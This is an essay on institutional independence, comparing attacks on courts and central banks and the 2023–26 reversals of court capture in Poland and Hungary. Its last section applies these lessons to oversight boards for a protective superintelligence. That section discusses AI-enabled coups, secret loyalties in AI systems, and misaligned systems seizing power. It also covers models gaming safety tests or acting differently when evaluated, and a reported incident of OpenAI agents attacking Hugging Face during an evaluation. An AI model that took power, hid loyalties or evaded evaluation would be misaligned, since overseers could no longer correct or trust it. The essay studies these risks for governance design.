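The usual explanations for why some bodies keep their independence are that rival groups appoint the custodians, outsiders enforce the rules, somebody can punish a government for interfering, and the custodians refuse to give in. The table compares these explanations across eight attacks. Germany's constitutional court and the ECB are not included because no government has made a determined attempt to capture either.

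| Attack | Rival appointers | Outside enforcement | Someone able to punish | Custodians refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, 1951 | Partly | Allies in Congress, no court | Weak | Yes | Held |
| Fed, 2025–26 | Partly | Courts, within weeks | Financial markets | Yes | Held so far |
| South Korea, 2024–25 | Yes | Parliament | Voters | Yes | Held |
| Colombia, 2010 | Yes | None | Weak; the president was popular | Yes | Held |
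| Turkey, 2019–21 | No | None | Currency markets | Two of three governors | Failed |
| Argentina, 2010 | Little | Courts, for about two weeks | Weak | Yes | Failed |
| Hungary, 2010–13 | Not after June 2010 | Weak | Weak | Yes, until 2013 | Failed |
| Poland, 2015–16 | No | European courts, years later | Protests, without effect | Yes | Failed |

Refusal appears in nearly every row, so it cannot explain why some bodies kept their independence and others lost it. Argentina's governor and the president of Poland's Tribunal resisted at least as stubbornly as anyone at the Fed. Refusal may still be necessary for independence, but that is close to true by definition, since a body that never refuses anything is hard to tell from a captured one.

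Financial markets protect independent bodies less reliably than their reputation suggests. Fear of a market reaction probably helped the Fed twice, when Trump backed away from firing Powell in April 2025 and when the Court applied a rule to the FTC and exempted the Fed from it on the same day. Yet the lira's collapse did not stop Erdoğan from interfering with Turkey's central bank, and Colombia's court kept its independence without any comparable protection. Comparing the two American rulings cannot isolate the effect of markets, because the Fed also differs from the FTC in its history and structure.

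Whether outside enforcement works seems to depend mostly on how soon it comes and whether officials obey. The order protecting Cook came about two weeks after her dismissal, and the Fed followed it. Argentina's judge acted faster, but police kept the governor out of the building just over two weeks later. The first European judgment on Poland's Tribunal came more than five years after the disputed elections.

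Of the possible protections, having rival appointers best matches the record of which bodies kept their independence. The appointers have to be real rivals, and the bodies that share appointments in Thailand and Iran are not. The protection also fails if one side can change the appointment rules alone, as Hungary's governing alliance did in 2010.

This result deserves limited confidence. Four explanations that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, but the table has only eight cases, all selected with their outcomes already known. The "partly" ratings are also judgments, which someone who expected a different result might have made differently. The explanations also tend to occur together. Countries where rivals share appointments are often countries where officials obey courts, and perhaps an older habit of restraint produces both.

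The bodies that nobody attacked are no easier to interpret. Germany's rules may have deterred an attack, or no German government may have wanted to make one. A body that gives in quietly can also look independent. For example, Nixon dismissed nobody in 1971 and left the Fed's statute alone, so a similar table drawn up the following year would probably have listed the Fed among the bodies that kept their independence.

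## Reversing a capture: Poland since 2023 and Hungary since 2026

Law and Justice lost its majority in Poland in October 2023, and Fidesz lost power in Hungary in April 2026. Each had filled the constitutional court with its own choices, and each successor had promised to restore the rule of law. Both new governments faced the same dilemma. They might never repair a captured court if they obeyed it, because its judges could strike down the repair, but overriding it would mean doing what they had condemned their predecessors for doing. Two days after the Hungarian election, Verfassungsblog's *The Case for Constitutional Disobedience* (2026) argued for breaking the rules in this situation.

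Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 with enough votes to pass ordinary laws, but not to override a president's veto or amend the constitution. In 2024 it passed an overhaul of the Constitutional Tribunal that barred anyone who had been a politician in the past four years from becoming a judge. President Andrzej Duda referred the law to the Tribunal, which gave the judges a say on a law meant to change their own court. Together, the president and the Tribunal kept it from taking effect.

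### Ignoring the Tribunal

The coalition also refused to recognize the Tribunal, and since 2024 it has withheld the Tribunal's rulings from the official journal. By November 2026, 85 rulings remained unpublished, according to Rzeczpospolita's *SN zajmie się nieopublikowanymi wyrokami TK. Sprawa ważna dla emerytur i sądów* (2026). That is nearly four times as many as Beata Szydło's government withheld in 2016.

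Tusk's government had a better reason than Szydło's for withholding the Tribunal's rulings. Szydło's government withheld rulings by judges whose election nobody seriously disputed. Tusk's argued that unlawful appointments had made the Tribunal illegitimate, and two European courts have since found serious faults in how some of its judges were appointed. But this argument applies to everything the Tribunal does, including rulings that help ordinary people and have nothing to do with the dispute.

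Part of the harm from leaving Constitutional Tribunal rulings unpublished has fallen on the people those rulings should help. In October 2026 Poland's highest administrative court remarked that someone who benefits from a Tribunal ruling cannot have an old case reopened until the government publishes the ruling, as Rzeczpospolita's *Sądy pierwszej instancji szukają wyjścia z klinczu, NSA zamyka drzwi* (2026) reported. A pensioner, for example, might be left with a pension calculated under a rule that the Tribunal had already struck down. Lawyers who spoke to the newspaper thought the remark settled nothing, which left lower courts unsure whether to reopen such cases.

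### Eight judges, three presidential oaths

The coalition left seats on the 15-member Tribunal vacant until March 13, 2026, when the Sejm elected six judges. President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, swore in two and refused the other four, citing doubts about the legality of their election. The Sejm had elected all six on the same day, so a fault in the procedure does not easily explain why he accepted two.

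The four looked for a way to take the oath without Nawrocki present. Under Polish law, judges take their oath *wobec* the president, a word that can mean "in the presence of" or "towards". On April 9 they swore the oath in parliament, before a notary, and sent it to Nawrocki in writing. If the word means "towards", his absence did not matter. His office called the plan a conscious violation of the law, and Poland's human rights commissioner agreed that the president must swear judges in. A deputy prime minister answered that Nawrocki was the one breaking the law, Notes from Poland reported.

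Bogdan Święczkowski, the Tribunal's president and a former member of the Law and Justice government, turned the four away when they came to work. In May the Tribunal upheld Nawrocki's right to refuse oaths, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026). That decision is hard to reconcile with the Tribunal's 2015 ruling that a president must swear in a properly elected judge at once.

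Andrzej Rzepliński had also kept three judges off the bench in 2016. They had taken the oath before the president but had not been validly elected. The four judges Święczkowski kept off had been elected but had not taken the oath before the president. Rzepliński's refusal defended the Tribunal against capture, while Święczkowski's helped to keep it captured.

In September the Sejm elected Maciej Berek to the constitutional court. He had been a minister until the month before, and Tusk had recently called him his "right-hand man". Some coalition deputies objected because the coalition's 2024 law would have barred him, according to Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026). Tusk replied that Berek's government work had been technocratic and nonpartisan, and praised his experience in constitutional law. Berek was the eighth judge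 the coalition had chosen, which gave it a majority of the 15 seats. Any eighth judge would have done that, so the need for a majority doesn't explain why Tusk picked a member of his own government.

Later that month prosecutors charged two senior Tribunal officials over their part in keeping the new judges out. The prosecutors report to Waldemar Żurek, who is both prosecutor general and justice minister. Święczkowski responded by opening proceedings that could have expelled the three new judges he had admitted, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026).

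The Venice Commission then published an opinion on the oath, and the next day, October 14, Berek took his in the way it recommended. Siedlecka (2026), in *Bitwa o TK. Zmęczenie wojną Święczkowskiego rośnie*, noted that such a recommendation is a strong argument that the oath counts, though it is not law. Święczkowski said he would not let Berek hear cases unless Nawrocki confirmed that the oath counted as sworn in his presence (Nasz Dziennik, *Bogdan Święczkowski o sytuacji w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym*, 2026).

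### The takeover of October 30

On October 30 the new judges entered the Tribunal while riot police surrounded it. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that the leadership was incapable of acting properly. She invoked a rule that lets the judge with the longest judicial experience act as head, and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for 30 days. Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) reported that Święczkowski's supporters cut through the fence with a power tool, but police kept him out. Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal on a state visit, ordered his plane back to Warsaw.

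In November the eight judges lifted both men's immunity so that prosecutors could charge them. The European Court of Human Rights refused Święczkowski's request for an emergency order to stop the proceedings, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court strips chief justice of immunity to face criminal charges* (2026). The new leadership then suspended him for 12 months, as Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026) reported. Święczkowski calls the takeover a coup d'état and says the decisions against him have no legal force. He has been looking for an office for a Tribunal "in exile", according to naTemat's *TK "na uchodźstwie"*.

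Tusk defended the takeover as a painful but necessary step after years of lawlessness. Some people who share his aim disagreed with the method. Maciej Nowicki of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights told the Associated Press that the legal basis for the suspension was doubtful and that the police presence had inflamed both sides. He thought Poland might need an entirely new set of judges chosen under new rules (ABC News, *What to know about the crisis around Poland's Constitutional Tribunal*, 2026).

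The constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski went further and argued that Polish law gives nobody the power to suspend the Tribunal's president in this way. The headline of his Rzeczpospolita article, *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (2026), raises the question of what would happen if another judge suspended Korwin-Piotrowska in turn. This is a good objection, because a later government with its own judges and police could copy the method.

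Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, describes the new judges as duly elected and traces the escalation to Nawrocki's refusals. He calls the oath largely ceremonial, but also says it completes a judge's election, which gives Nawrocki's side an argument.

The eight judges have a much better claim to their seats than the three whom Law and Justice put into occupied seats in 2015, because the eight seats were vacant. Their claim to have removed the Tribunal's president is weaker, because five of the eight had no oath that the president recognized, and they relied on a police force that answers to the government that had chosen them.

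### Which rulings count

On November 18 three chambers of Poland's Supreme Court resolved that the Tribunal's rulings bind everyone even if the government does not publish them. The Supreme Court's judges had taken the same position against Szydło's government in April 2016. This time the position helped Law and Justice, whose judges had issued most of the unpublished rulings.

The judges added that a ruling counts only if everyone on the panel swore the oath in the president's presence, although one of the judges suggested that a president might attend remotely in extraordinary circumstances, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Trzy izby SN o orzeczeniu TK* (2026). This condition would invalidate any ruling by a panel that included one of the five judges Nawrocki refused to swear in. It would not exclude the three judges whom the Sejm elected in 2015 to seats that were already filled, because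 Duda swore them in. Szadkowska (2026), in *Spór o TK. Sąd Najwyższy dolał benzyny do ognia*, complained that the judges had answered a question nobody asked and had undermined the retaken Tribunal's future rulings.

The government rejects the resolution too. Most of the more than 40 judges who adopted it were appointed under a procedure that dates from Law and Justice's time in office, and the court's longer-serving judges stayed away. Żurek called it a "pseudo-resolution" that could not repair defective rulings, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Żurek* (2026). By the end of November the two camps recognized different Tribunal presidents, judges and rulings.

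### Hungary: three months to an amendment

Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, had the votes in parliament that Tusk lacked. In April 2026 it won 54 percent of the vote and about 70 percent of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, pointed out that Fidesz had won almost the same shares in 2022. A strictly proportional system would have given Tisza about 107 of the 199 seats, well short of the 133 it needed to amend the constitution. Tisza could reverse the capture of the court because it benefited from the same electoral system that had let Fidesz carry it out.

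Parliament first passed an amendment in June that limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past terms, which ruled out Viktor Orbán's return. The much larger 17th Amendment followed on July 13. It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024 and who could have stayed until 2029. It also changed the Constitutional Court in several ways:

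- Judges must leave at 70 again, as they had to before Fidesz abolished the age limit. Four of the 15 judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, lost their seats on September 1, 2026.
- Terms fell from 12 years to nine, without re-election.
- The judges choose their own president again.
- The court regained full power to review tax and budget laws.

The last two changes limit Magyar's government as well as its successors, so a government that only wanted an obedient court would have had no reason to make them. The amendment also reduced the number of subjects that require a two-thirds vote, so a future government with a simple majority could change more of Tisza's laws.

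But parliament did not restore the pre-2010 committee that forced rival parties to agree on candidates. Tisza can therefore fill the four seats alone, under the rule that did most to let Fidesz capture the court.

### The court applies Fidesz's rule against Fidesz

Hungary's constitution already provided a way to remove a president, but the Constitutional Court would have had to decide the case. In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee considered it understandable that the government avoided this route. Fidesz had shaped the court, and the judges would have had no deadline for a decision.

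In June, before the government had published its draft, Sulyok asked the same judges whether parliament could use an amendment to end an official's term. Seven judges asked to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda.

In August the court rejected challenges to both amendments, ruling that it could review only whether parliament had followed the correct procedure, a limit Fidesz had written into the constitution in 2013. The petitioners had argued that the judges could examine a clause dismissing one person because it is not really a constitutional rule. Tímea Drinóczi's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) traces that argument to the court's 2012 ruling against Fidesz's Transitional Provisions. Polt, who was about to lose his own seat, accepted much of the argument in a dissent.

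Several judges in the majority disliked the amendments but said they had no power to review them. András Patyi wrote that he doubted some of the changes as a scholar but had to accept them as a judge. This could be evidence of integrity, since the judges applied a rule consistently even when it hurt the party that had put them on the court. Drinóczi gives a less generous explanation, that the ruling spared them from judging the old regime or the new one. The ruling also favored whichever party held two-thirds of parliament, as the 2013 ruling had.

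### Restoration or revenge

Defenders of the 17th Amendment say that Fidesz had left its appointees able to stop the new government from governing. For example, Hungary's Budget Council could veto the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. According to Gizińska, this is why the amendment abolished the council's veto.

The constitutional scholar Nóra Chronowski defended Sulyok's removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She argued that the removal was exceptional, openly named its target, and was meant to prepare for a new constitution. She doubted that Sulyok was now defending constitutional principle, because in 2025 he had signed without comment an amendment that allowed the suspension of some people's citizenship and gave the government a basis for banning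 Pride marches.

She also noted that Fidesz had used the constitution to end the terms of the Supreme Court's president and the data protection commissioner. But European courts ruled against Hungary over both dismissals, so these precedents support her critics' case more than hers.

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), published before the vote, objected that the government had ignored the impeachment procedure and given the public only five days to comment. It compared the new age limit of 70 to Fidesz's 2011 law forcing judges to retire at 62, which the EU's top court found unlawful. The comparison is fair on one point, because both laws applied to sitting judges almost immediately. But 70 was the court's old limit and is a common retirement age for European judges. Amnesty International Hungary also criticized the government's approach, according to UnHerd's *Can Péter Magyar destroy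 Orbánism forever?* (2026).

Fidesz called the amendment "constitutional revenge". The clause that best supports this charge bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from running again. It will exclude 22 of Fidesz's 52 members at the next election, while Tisza, as a new party, loses very little. Nobody has explained why restoring the rule of law required making this change before adopting a new constitution.

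The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which had spent years criticizing Fidesz, took a position between the two sides. It relied on a standard from the Venice Commission's March 2026 opinion on Poland. Under this standard, protection from removal is a means of preserving the rule of law, not an end in itself, so a government may set that protection aside to restore the rule of law if it gives clear public reasons, consults widely, avoids disproportionate harm and lets an independent procedure choose the successors.

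Hungary did poorly on at least three of these four conditions. The draft cited little more than lost public trust to justify removing Sulyok, the consultation was too short, and the opposition gained no say in choosing new judges.

*Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), by three of the committee's lawyers, argued that the government should have removed more judges, by a better rule. An age limit removes old judges whether or not their appointment was flawed. The paper proposed ending the term of every judge whom one side had chosen without meaningful participation by the opposition, and letting the current opposition help choose the replacements. This would have been a bigger intervention, but it would have matched the reason for intervening.

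The government let Hungary's judges decide whether to remove the Supreme Court's president, another Fidesz choice. Under the expected rules, parliament could recall him only if two-thirds of the judges who voted supported his removal. If only 60 percent did, he would stay in office, and the judges who had voted against him might fear retaliation.

Sulyok had also asked the Venice Commission whether his removal met European standards. The commission sent a delegation to Budapest in July and had planned to consider the case in October, but its opinion is now due at its session on December 11 and 12. Sadurski wrote that Magyar had decided to "fight fire with fire" and that the effect on Hungarian democracy remained to be seen.

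### What made repair possible

| | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in parliament | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
| Time from the election | Three years to enter the building | Three months to the amendment, under five to remove the judges |
| Main method | Withheld rulings, new judges, prosecutors and police | Constitutional amendment |
| Position on the court | Eight of 15 judges chosen, five without a recognized oath | Four of 15 seats to fill |
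| Main cost so far | 85 unpublished rulings and two claimants to lead the Tribunal | A precedent for ending any official's term by amendment |

Poland's reversal was slower than Hungary's mostly because Tusk lacked the votes to change the constitution. He had to wait until September 2026 for an eighth seat to fill. That was still quicker than the 4.8 years it would have taken with evenly staggered terms, because the terms of many Law and Justice judges ended close together.

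Poland might have reached a majority on the Tribunal with less damage if Nawrocki had sworn in the judges. A less partisan choice than Berek might have made Nawrocki's refusals harder to defend, but he had already rejected four others, and nothing in Polish law could force him to accept anyone.

Hungary's quick repair does not show that a low threshold for amendments is a good safeguard. If Tisza had won the same share of votes under a proportional system, Fidesz's judges and two-thirds laws would have stayed in place, and Magyar's position would have resembled Tusk's. The next party that wins a landslide can also use the low threshold.

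Both repairs depended on elections that the captured courts had not prevented. Iran's reformists won elections too, but the Guardian Council could veto their laws and keep many of them off the next ballot. A captured board that controlled a protective superintelligence might be able to stop its opponents before they won an election at all, so the board's designers could not count on the next government to repair it.

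Neither repair is secure. Law and Justice hopes to return to power in Poland's 2027 election, and it does not recognize the Tribunal's new leadership. In Hungary, Magyar's government has promised a new constitution after a year or more of consultation and a referendum. It says it will not exclude the other side, but Tisza could still adopt the text alone. If the new constitution again requires rival parties to agree on judges, Tisza will have given up the power to choose them alone, which Fidesz took in 2010.

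## What carries over to bodies overseeing a superintelligence

If several governments created a board to instruct a protective superintelligence, they could copy most of the rules that have protected courts and central banks. But some of those rules worked only because many people had to carry out these institutions' orders, or because voters and foreign courts could correct them later. A superintelligence might remove both conditions.

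### Drafting the charter

The best-supported advice is that members should owe their seats to appointers who are real rivals. A body might have nine seats, with each of three blocs of states choosing three members, and require six votes for every instruction. No bloc could then instruct the machine alone or block an instruction alone, since blocking takes four votes. But two blocs could still unite to use the machine against the third. To prevent this, the drafters could require support from all three blocs for any action against a member state's government. Each bloc would then have a veto, even if an engineered plague came from one of its own government laboratories. It is hard to think of a voting rule that avoids both problems.

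Amendments should need consent from every bloc instead of a fixed share of votes, which one faction may eventually win, as Hungary's governing alliance did in 2010. This would also make the drafters' own mistakes very hard to correct. Empty seats are easier to deal with. Members could stay until they are replaced, as German judges do, and new members' terms could begin when they are elected, so that no official could keep a seat empty by refusing to swear someone in.

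Rules for removing members would matter even more than they do at a central bank. A faction that controlled the Federal Reserve's board for a weekend could do little lasting harm, but one that controlled the superintelligence for that long might use it to stay in control for good. The rule that keeps Lisa Cook at work while judges consider her case is therefore worth copying. However, it would also keep in place an overseer who had taken bribes or was being blackmailed. To avoid this, each bloc could name a substitute for each of its members in advance. A court could then suspend a suspect member without changing the balance between the blocs, and nobody could gain a majority by inventing an accusation.

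The board would resemble a central bank more than a court, because the machine would carry out its instructions directly and no prime minister could ignore them. Disputes would instead be about whose instructions count. Two people now claim to lead Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, and a charter should settle in advance what the machine does in such a case. A cautious default would be to continue protective work already under way and accept no new instructions until an outside court rules. A faction about to lose a vote could then set up a rival board to block new instructions, so the court would have to rule within days. Courts can act that quickly. In Argentina, a judge took only one day to suspend the decree dismissing the central bank's governor.

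Control over who may become an overseer is harder to limit, because some of it is necessary. An overseer recruited by a foreign intelligence service would be a disaster, so someone has to check candidates. The overseers should not do this themselves. They also should not have the final word on what their charter means, since Iran's Guardian Council used that power to enlarge its control over elections. A separate panel could vet candidates if it applied written criteria, gave its reasons and allowed an appeal.

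Someone also has to watch the board. Iran's Assembly of Experts can formally dismiss the Leader, but the Leader's appointees decide who may sit in it, and its committee's findings are secret. The board's watchdog would need its own appointers, direct access to the board's records and a duty to publish. It would probably be safer if it had no power to give orders. Landau and Dixon advise building weaker bodies where democracy is fragile. That advice suits the watchdog better than the board, because there is less to gain from capturing a body that can only publish reports. But such a watchdog would depend on others to act on its findings.

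### Orders that need nobody's help

Constitutional courts and central banks have no soldiers or police, so people who misuse them usually need others to cooperate, and some of those others may refuse. Venezuela's attorney general, for example, denounced the ruling that took over parliament's powers, and the judges withdrew part of it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) is about what happens when that cooperation is no longer necessary. The report assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to govern. AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could replace many of these people. The report describes three ways this could lead to a coup. Leaders could build an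 AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could hide a secret loyalty inside a system that appears to serve everybody, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

A board that instructs a protective superintelligence has exclusive access to it by design, and the superintelligence must be loyal to something. Loyalty to the charter is safer than loyalty to the board's members, but somebody still has to interpret the charter. The drafters can't hope to rule out the dangers of exclusive access and open loyalty, but they could hope to rule out secret loyalties by letting rival blocs inspect how engineers trained the superintelligence.

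Officials can obstruct sound institutions too, as Poland's president did when he refused to swear in judges elected to the Constitutional Tribunal. This causes delay and confusion, but a captured guardian that nobody can obstruct might cause permanent harm.

Designers could put some people back by adopting Bostrom's suggestion of several independent permissions and requiring technicians in different countries to each approve an instruction. That might work for decisions that can wait a week, such as widening the mandate, but it would be much harder during a plague that gives the board only a few hours to act.

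### If nobody can undo a capture

Pressure to reverse a capture has come mostly from outside the captured body: from voters in Poland and Hungary, a shortage of dollars in Turkey, and European courts. People and institutions could also leave, as the Central European University did. If a guardian with worldwide reach were captured, there might be no outside force left to correct it and nowhere to move to.

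An illustration with invented numbers gives a sense of how much this matters. Let h be the chance that an uncaptured body becomes captured in any one year, and r the chance that a captured body recovers in any one year. Over a very long period, captures and recoveries must balance. If the body spends a share s of its time captured, then

(1 − s) × h = s × r, which gives s = h / (h + r).

If h is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, the body spends 1/11 of its time captured, or about 9 percent. Captures then last ten years on average, about as long as Poland's did. If r falls to 1 percent, the share rises to half. If r is zero, it rises to 100 percent, because the body will eventually be captured and never recover.

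| Yearly chance of capture | Long-run share of time captured, r = 10% | Long-run share of time captured, r = 0 | Chance of a century without capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 100% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 100% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% | 99% |

A country can tolerate a court like the one in the top row. But if capture is permanent, a guardian needs a yearly capture risk of about one in a thousand to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. No court or central bank has existed long enough to show that its rules are that good; Germany's Constitutional Court, among the best protected anywhere, is 75 years old.

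The formula unrealistically assumes that all years are alike and that a designer can change h without affecting r. A machine that made its overseers very hard to attack might also make them very hard to dislodge. If it cut h from 1 to 0.5 percent and r from 10 to 0.5 percent, captures would be rarer, but the long-run share of time captured would rise from 9 to 50 percent.

If people needed the guardian for only 20 years, perhaps until they had better vaccines and sensors, a 1 percent yearly risk of capture would leave an 82 percent chance that the board was never captured. This is a good argument for a mandate that expires, though a captured board would have a strong reason to extend it. The charter could also try to keep r above zero by forbidding the machine to interfere with elections, courts, the press or emigration, but somebody would have to enforce that ban against a board that wanted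 to break it.

### A machine that refuses

The machine might enforce the ban itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents, systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse to break the law for the person it works for, as a conscientious official should. For government work, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before officials entrust agents with power, they should verify that the agents obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. If this worked, it would restore some of the protection that human cooperation now provides.

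The proposal currently lacks a legal basis. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so they have no legal duties to follow, as O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. *Law-Following AI* proposes giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks to Spanish law for a comparable status but doubts that engineers can make legal compliance last. The legal gap would be easy to close for a guardian, because the treaty that created it could state its duties.

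Lawful capture is a bigger problem. Fidesz followed Hungary's amendment procedure at every step, so a machine that obeyed Hungarian law would have helped it. In Poland in December 2015, a machine trying to obey the law would have had to decide which of ten people held five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal, a question on which parliament and the Tribunal disagreed. A law-following machine would be most useful against open illegality, such as an order to ignore a final court ruling, but careful politicians rarely need to give such orders.

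A protective superintelligence could also expose capture early without refusing any instructions. It could record every instruction and every attempt to influence a board member, and send the record to all the appointing blocs within hours. By contrast, economists counted Nixon's contacts with the Federal Reserve decades too late to matter, and could do so only because archivists had kept his diaries. Reporting takes much less judgment than deciding what is lawful, especially if the superintelligence reports everything. The blocs would have to agree on a delay for operations that need secrecy.

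Critics can object that a machine with the power to refuse becomes the final custodian. If it may reject an order it considers unlawful, its reading of the charter prevails over the board's. Its human overseers then have only as much authority as it allows them, and nobody elected or appointed it.

Defenders can reply that refusing is a smaller power than commanding, but this is much less true for a guardian than for an ordinary assistant, whose refusals usually leave things as they were. Millions of people could die if a guardian refused to stop a plague, and if it refused to recognize newly elected overseers, the old ones would stay in office.

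The people who relied on the AI might also misjudge it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. Honest overseers who had replaced most human officials with AI would face the same risk.

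No one can yet verify that a very capable machine would refuse the orders it should refuse. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, describes joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior. A machine could therefore refuse every unlawful order in testing and still obey one later.

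A short list of forbidden actions looks safer than a general duty to obey the law, because it leaves the machine less to interpret. The list might forbid the machine to act against elections or courts, or to accept overseers who took office outside the charter's procedure. In doubtful cases the machine would stop and ask an outside court. If a faction had captured that court too, the machine would still have to decide for itself, so this design weakens the objection to letting it interpret the law but doesn't remove it.

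### Two bodies that already exist

Nobody has built a protective superintelligence, but two leading AI developers already have bodies that are supposed to hold them to a mandate. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Neither purpose meets Tucker's test that a goal can be specified, so much depends on who interprets them.

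Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. At first the trustees could choose one of five directors, and eventually they would be able to choose three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). When Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of its seven members.

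No competing bodies share the power to appoint the trust's members. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and existing trustees now pick new ones in consultation with Anthropic. This protects them from investors who want quick profits, but it gives nobody outside a way to correct the trust if its members gradually come to share the company's views. Trustees serve one-year terms, so if a simple majority is enough, three of the five could replace the other two within a year, far faster than the Federal Reserve's staggered terms allow.

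A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe in case the experiment goes wrong, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. This is a reasonable way to avoid being stuck with a bad design, but the trust's protection depends on the thresholds, which the announcement does not give.

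Even with a majority of directors, the trust does not instruct the company. Anthropic expects the trust to concentrate on long-range questions, and its main power is to replace directors. If the trustees learned that a model was dangerous, they could not order anyone to switch it off.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has more direct authority. It appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and can enforce them. The committee has used its power, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the agreements and considers the restructuring a loss for the public. The group cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee formally requested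 two delays and met no resistance.

The group also lists several warning signs, including the overlap between the two boards. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the Foundation oversees. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The agreements required that, within a year, a second director sit only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation has since appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so these companies seem to consider few people qualified.

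The two also have different financial interests. Anthropic's trustees own no part of the company, while the Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth almost $200 billion. The committee must consider only the mission when it makes safety decisions, but a long delay could still reduce what the Foundation has to spend on charity.

The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own for oversight. This seems to matter because people with the power to stop a model can use it only if they hear about the problem. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee at the time,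 though OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

### Evaluators modeled on bank examiners

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as an employee. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The Federal Reserve is one of the US regulators that place supervisors this way, so the proposal applies a central banking practice directly to AI companies.

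Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work under these terms. Anthropic said it made the arrangement because it wants to be accountable but cannot publish information that is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto what the six evaluators publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

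In November, OpenAI signed up four organizations on narrower terms, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes these terms unusually frankly. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks studying how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides what they may see. Transluce takes no payment and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

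Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction may not matter much for ordinary products, but a company that built a protective superintelligence would probably never release it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does receive the complete findings under the agreement, so it has a source of information that OpenAI's managers do not edit.

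According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research, another of the four, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought it fell short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic complained that no assessor could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

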